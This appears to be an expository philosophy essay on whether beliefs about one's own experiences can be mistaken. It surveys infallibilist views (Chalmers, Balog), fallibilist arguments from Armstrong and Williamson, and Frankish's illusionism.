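Katalin Balog's version, published in 2012, is based on quotation. The sentence "'Tree' has four letters" contains the word it is about. Balog thinks that people can similarly use an experience inside a thought to refer to itself or to experiences of its kind. If someone thinks "I have R" in this way, the thought contains an experience of the kind it is about, so Balog says that it cannot be false. Barz, in *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts*, finds this clearer than Chalmers's remark that the quality is somehow present inside the concept's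 sense. A sense is abstract, so nothing can literally be inside it. Barz allows that the mental quotation marks may be only a metaphor for some process that builds an experience into a larger representation.

### Barz's criticism

Barz reaches Balog's version by rejecting a series of bolder ones:

| Beliefs that supposedly cannot be false | Barz's objection |
|---|---|
| Any belief about one's own current mental state | Suppose a man's occasional headache is a certain brain state. A broken scanner convinces him that he is in that brain state when he isn't. |
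| Those in everyday terms, such as "pain", instead of scientific ones | He might rely on what someone else tells him, or on watching his own behaviour. |
| Those that also come from introspection | A professor sincerely judges that he believes women are as intelligent as men, but his spontaneous reactions show that he does not. |
| Those that are also about conscious episodes, such as pain | The everyday concept of pain includes its usual causes and effects. Scientists could produce a state that feels exactly like pain but never results from injury and never makes anyone want it to stop. Barz calls this state "prain". |
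| Those that are only about how an experience feels | Someone can mistake an experience of 48 speckles for one of 47. |
| Those that are only about simple qualities, such as the redness of an experience | The belief and the experience still seem to be separate things, so one could occur without the other. |

Including the experience in the belief is meant to answer the last of these objections. But Barz thinks that a belief can contain an experience and still be wrong about it. The experience of seeing a tomato has many features, including a colour and a slightly irregular shape. To form a concept of one of these features, a person has to attend to it and ignore the others. Suppose she attends to the shape, but her mind automatically smooths out the irregularities, so she forms a concept of a perfect circle. Her concept then contains an experience that it does not apply to, so if she thinks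 "I am having an experience of this kind", she is wrong.

Barz admits that this is extremely unlikely, given how human minds work. But the thesis is that such beliefs *cannot* be false, so one possible case is enough to refute it.

Chalmers could reply that the woman has not formed a direct concept, since her concept doesn't match the shape in her experience. This would protect his official thesis, which is true by definition, but not his suggestion that Nancy's kind of failure is the only kind. Nancy failed to pick out any shade, whereas this woman seems to have picked out a shape and then formed the wrong concept of it. If that can happen, picking out a quality does not guarantee that a belief about it is true. To keep his suggestion, Chalmers would have to say that she never really picked out the tomato's shape.

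Barz can find no counterexample to one version of this view. In this version, the quoted experience refers only to itself, not to a kind of experience. The person doesn't have to select a feature, so she can't select or represent one badly, and her thought "I am having *this*" is always true.

Even then, Barz denies that acquaintance explains why she is right. He compares her thought to the spoken sentence "I am uttering 'shoo-be-doo-be-doo' now", where the quoted words refer to their own utterance. Nobody can say this falsely, because saying it involves uttering the words. Barz calls a representation self-verifying if it could not exist without being true, and he thinks this is all there is to the infallibility of "I am having *this*".

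He supports this with two comparisons. Acquaintance is not enough for infallibility, because "I am *not* having *this*" involves the same acquaintance and is false. Nor is it necessary, because anyone who judges "I am thinking that it is raining" is thereby thinking that it is raining, whether or not she is acquainted with anything. (Barz acknowledges that philosophers who believe that thoughts have felt qualities would dispute this second example.)

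Barz's explanation is convincing, but it conflicts with Chalmers less than Barz suggests. Chalmers also derives infallibility from the way a direct belief is put together. He introduces acquaintance, a special relation people have to their experiences, to explain why they can form direct concepts of experiences but not of other things, such as heights. If a two-metre post looks one metre tall, a person who looks at it and forms a concept of its height will have a concept of one metre, because the post's height affects her concept only through how the post looks. Barz is willing to grant that people may need a relation like acquaintance to form a direct concept. It takes no insight to be right about "shoo-be-doo-be-doo", so his argument counts more against the view that infallible beliefs are evidence of special insight.

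### Whether anyone has such beliefs

Ross uses Nancy's case to argue for illusionism. If felt qualities are real, Ross says, then the facts about them do not depend on what anyone believes, so people must be able to get those facts wrong however closely they attend. Nancy's case is supposed to show how this could happen. But Nancy believes that her experience is a uniform red, and nobody can check whether she is right. Chalmers originally called her experience "veridical", meaning that it represented the square accurately, so it was natural to assume that her experience had two shades, as the square did. He left the word out when he republished the material in 2010, and Ross thinks that the two shades are then a mere stipulation. Illusionists avoid this problem because they think there are no facts about felt qualities for Nancy to get wrong.

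Ross is right that nothing in the story confirms that Nancy's experience had two shades. Nancy could look again and notice a boundary, but looking again might have changed her experience. However, a belief can be false even if nobody could show that it is. Realism also does not require every belief about a felt quality to be fallible. On Chalmers's account, Mary's belief depends on the red quality, which would have been there even if she had formed no belief about it. Ross assumes that the belief and the quality remain distinct, which Chalmers denies.

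An illusionist has a simpler reply. "A direct phenomenal belief cannot be false" would be true even if nobody had ever had one, just as "a bachelor cannot be married" would be true even if there were no bachelors. If there are no felt qualities, nobody has ever had a direct phenomenal belief. Chalmers thinks that Mary's zombie duplicate would be in this position, and that her concept would be empty. His case for direct beliefs assumes that Mary learns about a real quality when she sees the tomato, which a strong illusionist rejects. So the thesis cannot refute illusionism, which the appeal to acquaintance also failed to do.

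Stratman also denies that anyone has the safe beliefs, though he doesn't doubt that there are conscious experiences. Horgan and Kriegel's thesis is about occurrent beliefs, which are conscious events in a person's mind, unlike the belief that Paris is in France, which a person keeps while asleep. Stratman argues that there are no occurrent beliefs, because a mental state is a belief only if it can endure after the person's initial experience of judging. By "endure" he means that the whole state is present at each moment, unlike an event such as a football match, which has a first half and a second half. If he is right and Horgan and Kriegel's thesis implies that occurrent beliefs exist, the thesis is false. If it only describes what such beliefs would be like, it is true but applies to no actual beliefs.

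The argument also counts against Chalmers's view, because a direct phenomenal belief cannot outlast the experience it contains. His example of someone who forms a concept just before she dies does not answer the argument, because her concept could have lasted if she had lived, whereas R could not have outlasted the experience. But an ache can last an hour, so a direct belief about it might last well beyond the person's first judgement.

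A more general reply is to call these states judgements instead of beliefs. Gertler and Barz write about judgements, and Barz chose that word because philosophers normally take beliefs to be lasting dispositions. A judgement can be true or false, so it can be infallible. But Horgan and Kriegel wanted to show that people know their own experiences better than they know anything else, and many philosophers think that knowledge requires belief. If a lasting belief forms only after the experience has ended, it depends on memory, which can go wrong.

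### How much knowledge is left

Knowing something takes more than being unable to be wrong about it. Chalmers says a direct belief has some justification because the person is acquainted with the quality, not because the belief is infallible. Other things can outweigh that justification, as when someone is so confused that she also believes the opposite. *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* (2021) argues more generally that a person should not hold certain beliefs, even though she could not be wrong about them, because forming them would immediately make her overall state of belief worse.

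Chalmers also suggests that acquaintance might make some direct beliefs certain, by letting a person rule out every situation in which those beliefs would be false. The philosopher Tim Bayne objected that acquaintance could do this only for someone who is attentive and clear-headed, and that she cannot be certain that she is. Chalmers replied that this would at most prevent her from being certain that she is certain, and that she could still be certain that she is having the experience. He says that his suggestion needs further work.

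Suppose Mary does know that this quality is R. She knows more than she would on Barz's narrowest version, which is about a single experience and does not classify it, because R is a concept of a quality that other experiences could share. But she can do very little with this knowledge without forming a fallible belief. If she wonders whether she saw the same quality a minute ago, she has to rely on her memory. If she wants to tell a friend about it, she has to use a word like "red", which gets its meaning from red objects. Chalmers accepts that no public word has the same meaning as R.

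Chalmers does think direct beliefs can support more useful ones. Suppose Mary has a standing concept of red, S, with the same content as R. He thinks she is justified in believing that R is S simply because she has both concepts. From "this quality is R" she can then infer "this quality is S", which is close to "I am having a red experience". This inference gives her a reason for the ordinary belief but does not make it infallible, since someone who mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one also thinks her standing concept matches what she feels.

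## The view that experience is real but any belief about it can be false

Fallibilist realists agree with Chalmers that Mary has a real experience of red when she sees the tomato, but they think any belief she forms about it could be false. Some philosophers, such as Eric Schwitzgebel, cast doubt on introspection by pointing to mistakes people seem to make. Others offer general arguments, which would apply even to someone who had never made a mistake about her own experience.

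### Armstrong's argument from distinct existences

In 1963 the philosopher David Armstrong argued, using a principle from Hume, that an experience and a belief about it are distinct, so either could exist without the other. Armstrong was a materialist who thought of introspection as the brain scanning itself. According to Lai, he compared this to a man eating himself and insisted that the scanner must be distinct from what it scans, as an eater is from what he eats.

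Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. If two things have no parts in common, either could exist without the other.
2. A person's belief that she is having a certain experience has no parts in common with that experience.
3. So the belief could exist without the experience, and the experience without the belief.

If the belief existed without the experience, it would be false.

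The first step refers to parts because two things can be different without being separable. A set whose members are Ann, Bob and Carol is different from Ann, but it couldn't exist without her.

Frank Jackson, who devised the Mary thought experiment, objected that a husband and his wife are two people, yet nobody can be a husband without having a wife. Barz replies that if Queen Elizabeth had never been born, Prince Philip could still have existed, but he wouldn't have been her husband.

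The philosopher David Lewis suggested that "belief" might work rather like "husband", which applies to a man only if he has a spouse. Suppose one brain state normally plays the role of pain and another normally plays the role of believing that one is in pain. The second could occur without the first, as Armstrong says. But if "believing that one is in pain" partly means being in a state that never occurs without pain, the second state would not then count as that belief. Someone in the second state alone might still cry out and ask for a painkiller, and she would avoid a false belief only because we didn't call her state a belief. This definition makes the belief infallible without making the person any better at detecting pain.

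Lai doubts that anyone can really conceive of the belief without the experience. In his example, a car horn blares outside your window and sounds to you like a blaring horn, but you believe that it sounds to you like birdsong. Lai finds this incoherent, and thinks such cases seem possible only when we imagine them happening to someone else. He claims only that the dispute ends in a stalemate. But his example involves an enormous mistake. It is much easier to imagine making a small one, like the dental patient who took a feeling of pressure for a dull pain, and a small mistake is enough to make a belief false.

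### If some beliefs contain the experience

Chalmers, Gertler, and Horgan and Kriegel reject Armstrong's second step because they think some beliefs contain the experience they are about. Materialists can hold this view too, since, as Lai points out, the brain state involved in having an experience might be part of a larger brain state involved in introspecting it.

Even if they are right, much of Armstrong's conclusion still holds. Chalmers himself accepts that ordinary beliefs such as "I am in pain" are fallible, and his view allows for experiences that nobody forms a belief about. Barz's example of the smoothed-out tomato suggests that even a belief that contains an experience could misdescribe it.

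Armstrong's argument shows only that people can be wrong about their experiences. It would be just as sound if such mistakes were extremely rare.

### Feeling cold without being in a position to know it

Timothy Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) is about knowledge. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. This is weaker than self-intimation, because she might be in a position to know without having considered the question. But if she is in a position to know, and has done everything she can to decide whether she is in the condition, she does know.

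*Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013) gives a clear version of Williamson's example. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold.

Srinivasan discusses an invented unit of felt cold, the freezon, which she takes from Berker's *Luminosity Regained*. Suppose the woman's feeling falls steadily from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and she feels cold whenever it is above zero. Williamson divides the morning into milliseconds, but 10,000 equal steps make the arithmetic easier. The feeling falls by 0.01 freezons in each step, which lasts about two seconds if noon is six hours after dawn.

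| Step | Freezons | Does she feel cold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dawn) | 50.00 | Yes |
| 4,998 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 4,999 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | No |
| 10,000 (noon) | −50.00 | No |

If feeling cold is luminous, she knows that she feels cold at every step up to 4,999. But Williamson thinks that knowledge needs a margin for error. On his view, she knows at one step that she feels cold only if she still feels cold at the next. She feels cold at step 4,999 but not at step 5,000, so at step 4,999 she does not know that she feels cold. She is already trying as hard as she can to find out, so she is not in a position to know it either.

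The argument doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. If luminosity and the margin both held, then if she felt cold at step 0, she would know it, and if she knew it, she would also feel cold at step 1. Repeating this reasoning at each step implies that she still feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot.

Knowledge requires a margin because a lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge. Srinivasan imagines someone who looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen showing a picture of rain. This person doesn't know that it is raining, because they would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, if the woman could easily have still believed at step 5,000 that she felt cold, she was partly lucky to be right two seconds earlier.

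Perhaps she does stop believing it at exactly step 5,000. Srinivasan thinks this isn't enough, because people tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who thinks a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles will be disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. So even if the woman stopped in time, she could easily have carried on believing it.

Under Williamson's conclusion, the woman can still know at dawn that she is freezing, and her belief is true even at step 4,999. Merlo argues in *Privileged access without luminosity* that someone can accept this conclusion and still hold that people's beliefs about their own mental states are mostly or always right.

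This defence of the margin assumes that beliefs about experience are fallible. One of its premises is that the woman could easily have believed that she felt cold when she didn't, which a defender of infallibility denies. *Discrimination and Self-Knowledge* goes further and argues against infallibility itself, on the grounds that people's powers of discrimination are imperfect.

### When the belief stops with the feeling

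Berker's objection starts by supposing that once a person has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold, she never believes that she feels cold when she doesn't. There is then no similar situation in which she falsely believes that she feels cold, so her belief doesn't need a margin for error. Berker says that Williamson cannot simply assume that feelings and beliefs are not connected in this way.

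In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) describes how such a connection might work. The brain state that makes his character Mr Davis feel cold is also Mr Davis's belief that he feels cold, so the belief stops when the feeling does and is never false.

Mr Davis also has what Weatherson calls judgemental beliefs about his feelings, which he forms by a kind of inner perception. Weatherson allows that Williamson's argument may work against these beliefs. They can be as complex as "I feel cold if and only if it is Monday", whereas the beliefs that are themselves feelings are always simple. Weatherson also says it is an open question whether human minds work like Mr Davis's, so he concludes only that Williamson has not ruled out luminous states.

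Srinivasan answers by switching from belief to confidence. She imagines Mirra, who looks at a row of real barns with a row of fakes behind it. Mirra believes something only when she is at least 70% confident of it. She is 70% confident that the first row is barns and 69% confident that the second is. Mirra has no false belief, but Srinivasan thinks it odd to say that Mirra knows the first row is barns when she is almost as confident that the fakes are barns. In the same way, the woman's belief might end at step 5,000 while her confidence hardly changed.

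Berker thinks this requirement is too strict, because a person whose confidence fades in step with her feeling seems as reliable as anyone could be. Srinivasan replies with the example of Henry, who watches glasses fill with water. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always matches how full it is, so when it is obviously only a fifth full, he is still 20% confident that it is at least half full. Confidence that matches in this way can therefore be less than perfectly reliable. But the example doesn't show that knowledge requires what Srinivasan says it does. The case for that requirement rests on how people react to examples like Mirra's.

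Srinivasan accepts that feeling cold would be luminous for a creature whose confidence dropped suddenly at the point where it stopped feeling cold, but doubts that people's confidence behaves this way, since physical systems rarely change so abruptly. Phillips (2024), in *Luminosity and the Phenomenal*, replies that confidence might still change abruptly even if everything in the brain changes smoothly.

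Phillips nevertheless thinks the beliefs in Berker's reply are of little value. He argues that if a person can think a certain thought about feeling cold only while she feels cold, she can't use that thought to work out what her feeling implies or rules out. Chalmers would disagree, since he thinks Mary can draw inferences from her direct beliefs. But the ordinary beliefs she reaches this way are fallible.

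Daniel Stoljar does not require luminosity to hold in every case. In *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, he compares introspection to the capacity to avoid obvious contradictions, which rational people have. According to *152. Daniel Stoljar*, an episode of the podcast Friction, he argues in his recent book that a theory of introspection needs only "generic" luminosity. A generic claim, such as "dogs have four legs", can have exceptions. On this view, Williamson's woman is an exception, and a fallibilist can agree that people normally know what they are feeling.

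### Whose word is final

Richard Rorty thought that convention gives people special authority about their own thoughts and sensations. On his 1970 definition, which Tortoreto (2024) sets out in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, a belief is incorrigible if no accepted procedure would make it rational to believe the opposite. If a woman sincerely says that she has a headache, her doctor has no accepted way to overrule her. Her belief could still be false, so Rorty's view is compatible with fallibilism.

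Rorty applied this only to thoughts and sensations. A person's later behavior can count against her claims about her beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, a man who says he wants to leave his job may turn down every offer. Rorty thought that the briefer such states are, the closer they come to being incorrigible, so a sudden fright is much like a sensation in this respect.

The convention that people have the final say about their own thoughts and sensations could change. If neuroscientists learned to identify these by observing the brain, people might come to trust the scan when it conflicted with what someone said. Rorty thought incorrigibility was what made something mental, so he argued that if people lost this authority, there would no longer be any reason to talk about minds.

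Tortoreto accepts Rorty's account of incorrigibility but rejects that last step. Suppose a scan shows that a woman is thinking of her mother, although she says she isn't thinking of anything. People would still want to know why she was thinking of her mother and why she lied, and they would need to talk about her mind to explain either. The example supports fallibilist realism even better if the woman was sincere, because the scan would then have corrected her belief without making her thought any less real.

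Tortoreto also imagines a patient who reports intense pain when scans show no matching brain activity, and argues that we should accept the patient's report. That seems right given how little we can currently learn from scans. But Rorty imagined a far more advanced science, and it is less clear that we should always believe the patient over a method that had never been wrong before.

Tortoreto also gives the example of the Hogans, conjoined twins whose brains are connected and who report being aware of each other's sensations. Tortoreto thinks that even when they share a sensation, no procedure could correct either twin about it. But if one twin called it burning and the other called it throbbing, each would have some reason to doubt her own description.

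Tortoreto suggests that incorrigibility may come in degrees. A person with a vague sense of melancholy may be the final authority on whether she is feeling something, but not on exactly what. Tortoreto extends the idea to blindsight, in which people respond to things they say they cannot see. This stretches the meaning of "incorrigibility" too far, since these people have no belief about what they are seeing that could be incorrigible.

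### Sorting judgements by how easily they could be wrong

Caporuscio (2021), in *Introspection and Belief*, also thinks that security comes in degrees, and arranges judgements about a single headache in order:

| Judgement | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| "I am feeling this." | It couldn't, according to Caporuscio. |
| "I am feeling something negative." | The feeling is not negative. |
| "I am feeling pain." | The feeling is negative, but it is not pain. |
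| "I am feeling a throbbing pain on the right side of my head." | The pain is not throbbing, or it is somewhere else. |

Each judgement contains more information than the one before, and is easier to get wrong because it depends on more of the person's other beliefs. The last one requires her to know what throbbing pain is like and which side is her right. Caporuscio calls this a trade-off between information and protection from error.

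She thinks that people form the more informative judgements in much the same way as they conclude from dark clouds that it is going to rain. A feeling prompts them to look for possible explanations, often unconsciously, and they accept the one that fits best with their other beliefs. This can go wrong in several ways:

- **A missing concept.** Someone who has never heard of intrusive thoughts might mistake hers for desires.
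- **A false background belief.** A woman has an undetected parasite that leaves her hungry after a three-course lunch. She has a deadline tomorrow and assumes that she can't be hungry, so she takes the feeling for anxiety.
- **A motive.** A man is angry with a friend for petty reasons. He doesn't want to be someone who holds grudges, so he concludes that he isn't angry.

These cases are invented, so they show how mistakes could happen but not that they do. Scott Alexander could say that the woman's body is hungry while she really does feel anxious. But Armstrong argued only that a belief could exist without the experience it is about, and Caporuscio adds a description of ordinary ways people might come to have such a belief.

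Caporuscio thinks the judgement "I am feeling this" is infallible, so she is not a fallibilist about every judgement. A stricter fallibilist could reply that the word "this" might not refer to any experience.

### What the position keeps and what it gives up

According to fallibilist realism, Mary's experience has its red quality whatever she believes about it, and that quality makes her beliefs about it true or false. She can still know a great deal about it. *Calibrating Introspection* defends a moderate scepticism on which people learn about their minds by introspecting, though introspection sometimes fails.

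Fallible reports can also be useful. Caporuscio gives the example of people with synaesthesia who see colours when they look at numerals. Scientists have known about this since at least the nineteenth century because people described their experiences. In 2001 Ramachandran and Hubbard showed that these colours affected how synaesthetes visually grouped the numerals in a display, which supported the claim that they were seeing the colours and not just remembering them. Designing that experiment required more specific reports than "I am feeling this."

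Fallibilists give up the idea that some beliefs about experience are immune from correction. A person may have excellent reasons to think she is in pain, but she can't end an argument by saying that such beliefs are never false. Fallibilists also have to explain why introspection often seems so secure. *Introspective Insecurity* says this is a problem for theories on which people have no special first-person way of knowing their experiences. It is less of a problem for Armstrong, because a brain that scans itself has a special way of knowing its own states, and the scanner may be very reliable.

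Fallibilists also have to say whether the belief that there is any experience at all can be false. They can't call it infallible without abandoning their view that every belief about experience can be false. If Armstrong's argument works for every such belief, someone could hold this one even if there had never been any experiences.

People who hold this view can say that a belief may be fallible and still almost certainly true, like the belief that other people exist. They can add that the mistakes in Caporuscio's examples are about what someone is feeling. The woman who mistakes hunger for anxiety is still feeling something, so even many mistakes like hers would not suggest that nobody feels anything.

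But strong illusionists do not have to rely on mistakes like hers, because they can say that people would believe in felt qualities whether or not there were any. To answer them, a fallibilist needs a reason to think the belief is true, and "I can tell by introspecting" relies on the process that illusionists distrust. Friction reports that Stoljar argues against illusionism by rejecting "revelation", roughly the idea that having an experience reveals what it really is. If he is right, experiences could exist even if they were very different from what people take them to be. That would undermine one argument for illusionism, but it would not by itself show that experiences exist.

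## The view that phenomenal experience is itself an illusion

Fallibilist realists think people can misjudge what they are feeling. Strong illusionists think nearly everyone also makes a much bigger mistake by believing that experiences have felt qualities at all. Frankish's *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) popularised the name "illusionism", though Daniel Dennett and others had defended versions of the view for decades.

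Frankish introduces illusionism by comparing felt qualities with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. In both cases there are three ways to respond:

| | Someone seems to move objects by thought | Experiences seem to have felt qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Radical realism | She does, and physics needs new forces to explain it. | They do, and explaining them will take something radically new, as dualists think. |
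| Conservative realism | She does, using a known force such as electromagnetism. | They do, and the qualities are physical. |
| Illusionism | She doesn't, and we should find out how the trick works. | They don't, and we should find out why they seem to. |

Realists face the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain how felt qualities come to exist. Illusionists instead have to explain why people are so sure that they have felt qualities, which Frankish calls the illusion problem.

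Someone could believe in felt qualities only because she had accepted a bad theory, in which case a better theory might change her mind. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, reserves the word "illusionism" for the view that experience would still seem to have felt qualities whatever theory she accepted, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after she has measured them. On this view, even a convinced illusionist who burns her hand is strongly inclined to judge that the burn has a felt quality.

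### What illusionists deny and what they keep

When a woman sees a red card in good light, her brain enters a distinctive state. Illusionists accept that this state affects what she thinks and does, and that she can notice it by introspecting. Frankish is even willing to call it a conscious experience. He denies only that it has a felt quality of redness. In a later paper, *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) notes that some critics nevertheless think illusionists deny consciousness itself.

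Frankish explains pain the same way. A person who stubs her toe is in a state that represents damage, demands her attention, upsets her and makes her want it to stop. He thinks introspection misses some of this detail and represents the whole state as one simple quality, the way the pain feels.

Whether the belief "I am in pain" is false depends on what "pain" means. Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, says that the belief is often true if the word refers to the physical state that introspection tracks, but always false if it refers to a state with a felt quality. An illusionist can therefore agree that a patient is in pain in the first sense and needs a painkiller.

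Frankish distinguishes two meanings of "there is something it is like" in the same way. If the phrase means that a creature's experiences have felt qualities, there is nothing it is like to be anyone. If it means that the creature represents its own experiences to itself, there is something it is like to be a person, and also to be a zombie, because a zombie has the same brain mechanisms. Frankish accepts that people are zombies in the technical sense but rejects Chalmers's description of a zombie as a creature for whom "all is dark inside".

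Carlsmith (2021), in *Grokking illusionism*, thinks Frankish is "squirming a bit" here. Nobody supposed that zombies lacked introspective mechanisms, and philosophers have mostly used "what it is like" to talk about felt qualities. Carlsmith would prefer illusionists to say outright that there is nothing it is like to see green or fall in love. He is right about how philosophers use the phrase, and Frankish's gentler wording makes illusionism easier to accept without changing what it denies.

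Illusionists also have to be careful about what kind of illusion they have in mind. Someone who hallucinates a tomato ordinarily has an experience of red. If the illusion of felt redness worked like that, it would involve a felt redness of its own, and Frankish agrees that this would defeat the theory. He therefore says that the introspective representations have no felt qualities either. A representation does not need to have the property it represents, just as the word "red" can be printed in black. (Many philosophers reply that seeming to have a felt quality is already having one.)

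Illusionists still have to explain how a brain could represent felt qualities if there have never been any. A photograph is of a particular tomato partly because that tomato helped to cause it, but a felt quality that doesn't exist can't cause anything. Frankish suggests, as one possibility, that people combine a general idea of a simple, directly known inner quality with an ability to recognise particular brain states. He compares this to a gullible spectator at a séance who talks about "that kind of ectoplasm". She may be looking at a real piece of cloth, but she describes it as something that doesn't exist.

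Realists such as Chalmers and Balog seem to have an easier way to explain how a concept of red represents the red quality, because they think the concept can contain that quality. Frankish replies that building iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. Some mechanism would have to detect the quality and pass the information to the rest of the mind, and an illusionist could then appeal to the same mechanism. Balog could answer that a quoted word does refer to itself because of the quotation marks, but she would then have to explain what does their job in the brain.

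### Why Frankish thinks there is no middle position

Weak illusionists hold that felt qualities are real, but that introspection makes them seem private, indescribable or non-physical when they are not. Many physicalists hold this view. Frankish thinks it is unstable. He explains why using the idea of a quasi-phenomenal property, a physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as a felt quality. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property of the woman's brain state typically makes her represent herself as having a red felt quality.

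Frankish asks weak illusionists what is left of a felt quality once it is no longer private, indescribable and so on. They could answer in two ways:

- **Nothing is left except a physical property that makes people believe in felt qualities.** Then only quasi-phenomenal properties exist, and the weak illusionist has become a strong one. If a performer moves a spoon with a hidden magnet, calling the magnet a psychic power does not make psychic powers real.
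- **Something is left that people really feel.** Then the weak illusionist has to explain how a physical property could be like that, which is the hard problem again. Frankish doubts that anyone can do this without radical changes to science. If he is right, the weak illusionist has to become a radical realist.

Tartaglia (2016), in *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, rejects physicalism but agrees that there is no stable position between physicalist illusionism and rejecting physicalism.

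Physicalists often reply that felt qualities seem non-physical only because of the special concepts people use to think about them. On this view, red surprises Mary because she could not have reasoned her way from her physical concepts to her new concept of red. Frankish answers that the new concept must still be a concept of how red feels. If it meant only "this thing I am detecting, whatever it is", nobody would find it hard to believe that the thing was physical.

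Eric Schwitzgebel's *New Essay in Draft* (2016) defines phenomenal consciousness by example. Sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams have it, and the release of growth hormone does not. He thinks that even people who reject dualism, privacy and infallibility should accept that phenomenal consciousness, defined this way, exists.

Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, replies that such definitions only look innocent. He thinks the concept people pick up from the examples has built-in assumptions that make phenomenal consciousness hard to fit into a physical world. He also advises illusionists not to redefine "phenomenal consciousness" just so they can keep saying it exists.

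Examples do not settle this disagreement. Suppose villagers explain the word "witch" by pointing at several women. If they mean only "women like these", witches exist. But if they all assume the women have magic powers, it is better to say there are no witches. Schwitzgebel and Kammerer disagree about how much people assume when they pick out their experiences.

Carlsmith suspects that the difference between weak and strong illusionism is largely a matter of terminology, because both sides could agree about everything that happens in the brain. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024) allows that on some theories the difference is merely verbal. But the choice of words affects whether people count as wrong about their experience. A weak illusionist will say that "I have phenomenal experiences" is true, though people misunderstand what those experiences are, while a strong illusionist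 will say the sentence is false.

### A computer screen, an impossible triangle and the colour of a tomato

Illusionists use several analogies to make their view easier to imagine. Dennett compares introspection to using a computer. To delete a file, a person drags a picture of a document onto a picture of a bin. The computer contains no little document or bin, but the pictures let her control it without understanding how it works. Dennett thinks the colours and pains people find when they introspect are also simplified stand-ins, in this case for complicated events in the brain, and that people use them to manage their own minds. This suggests why a brain might represent itself inaccurately, since an accurate representation would be far too complicated to use.

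Dennett stresses that the comparison has limits, because the brain has no screen and no inner user to watch one. Frankish adds that the illusion does not need an inner audience. Once the brain has represented a state as having a felt quality, many unintelligent subsystems can each produce part of the reaction to it.

Nicholas Humphrey compares sensations to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist in three dimensions. The psychologist Richard Gregory designed a real object that looks just like a Penrose triangle from one angle and like an ungainly construction from most others. Humphrey suggests that the brain produces states that look unremarkable to a scientist but seem magical to the person who introspects them. This would explain why neuroscientists never come across anything like a felt quality. Humphrey also thinks that evolution favoured the illusion because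 it gives creatures a new interest in being alive. (He once accepted the label "illusionist", but now calls himself a "phenomenal surrealist".)

Derk Pereboom compares introspection with colour vision. Vision arguably represents a ripe tomato as having a redness on its surface that resembles the sensation it causes. If surfaces have no such property, vision misrepresents every coloured object people see. Pereboom's *qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis* is that introspection may likewise represent every experience as having a qualitative nature that it lacks. He claims only that this is an open possibility. He suggests that it may seem less believable than the claim about colour because people can check their vision by moving closer or using instruments, but have no comparable way to check introspection.

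Pereboom's analogy shows that a mistake can be universal and go unnoticed for a very long time. But it also shows why illusionism is hard to believe. Philosophers who said that tomatoes are not really red in this sense could add that the redness is in our experience instead. Illusionists deny that too, and they can't locate the redness anywhere else.

The other two analogies have a similar weakness. The document looks a certain way to the computer user, as Gregory's object does to the viewer, and a realist will say these looks are what needs explaining. The analogies make it plausible that introspection simplifies and distorts, but they do not show that it could represent felt qualities if none had ever existed.

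### The argument from anomaly

Frankish's case for illusionism includes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If something resists physical explanation, or people can detect it from only one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.
2. Felt qualities resist physical explanation, and only the person who has them can detect them.
3. People could be mistaken in believing that they have felt qualities.
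4. So they probably are mistaken.

The second step relies on considerations that philosophers usually use to support dualism. Zombies seem conceivable, and Mary seems to learn something that no physical theory could have taught her. Frankish thinks these considerations support illusionism at least as well.

He defends the third step by arguing that a felt quality could not affect a person's thoughts unless her mind represented it. He imagines a creature that has felt qualities but no introspective representations of them. The creature could not form beliefs about these qualities, remember them or tell anyone about them. People must therefore rely on such representations, which can be inaccurate.

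Believers in acquaintance say that we are directly aware of felt qualities. Frankish answers that this would not help them much, because as soon as a person thought or talked about a quality, she would be using a representation of it, which could be wrong. Chalmers agrees about almost all beliefs, but makes an exception for a belief that contains the quality itself. The third step is therefore no more secure than Frankish's case against that exception.

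The first step also needs care, because real things can resist explanation for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists knew of no energy source that could have kept the Sun shining for as long as geologists thought the Earth had existed. Sunshine was real, but physicists had not yet discovered nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun.

Frankish could reply that anyone can see and measure sunshine, whereas only one person can detect a given felt quality. This difference is important. If only one person in a crowded room sees a ghost, we have good reason to doubt the ghost, because the others would have seen a real one. But even if pains have felt qualities, nobody would expect other people to feel them, so the fact that they don't is much weaker evidence against those qualities.

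The argument is therefore most persuasive to people who are already confident that physics can explain everything. In a podcast episode, PRISM's *Keith Frankish*, he appeals to the history of biology to encourage that confidence. People once thought living things needed a special vital force, until genetics and evolution made it unnecessary. Biologists gave up the vital force, but they did not give up life, and Frankish recommends doing the same with felt qualities and consciousness. (He has another argument, which is that people would believe in felt qualities whether or not they had any.)

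### The authority of a novelist

If felt qualities do not exist, people cannot be authorities on which ones they have. But it seems odd to correct someone who says a card looks red to her. Dennett suggested in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that her authority is like a novelist's. Nobody asks how Arthur Conan Doyle found out the colour of Sherlock Holmes's easy chair, or suspects that he got it wrong. Dennett similarly gives people "total, dictatorial authority" over the account of how things seem to them, but not over what is happening in them.

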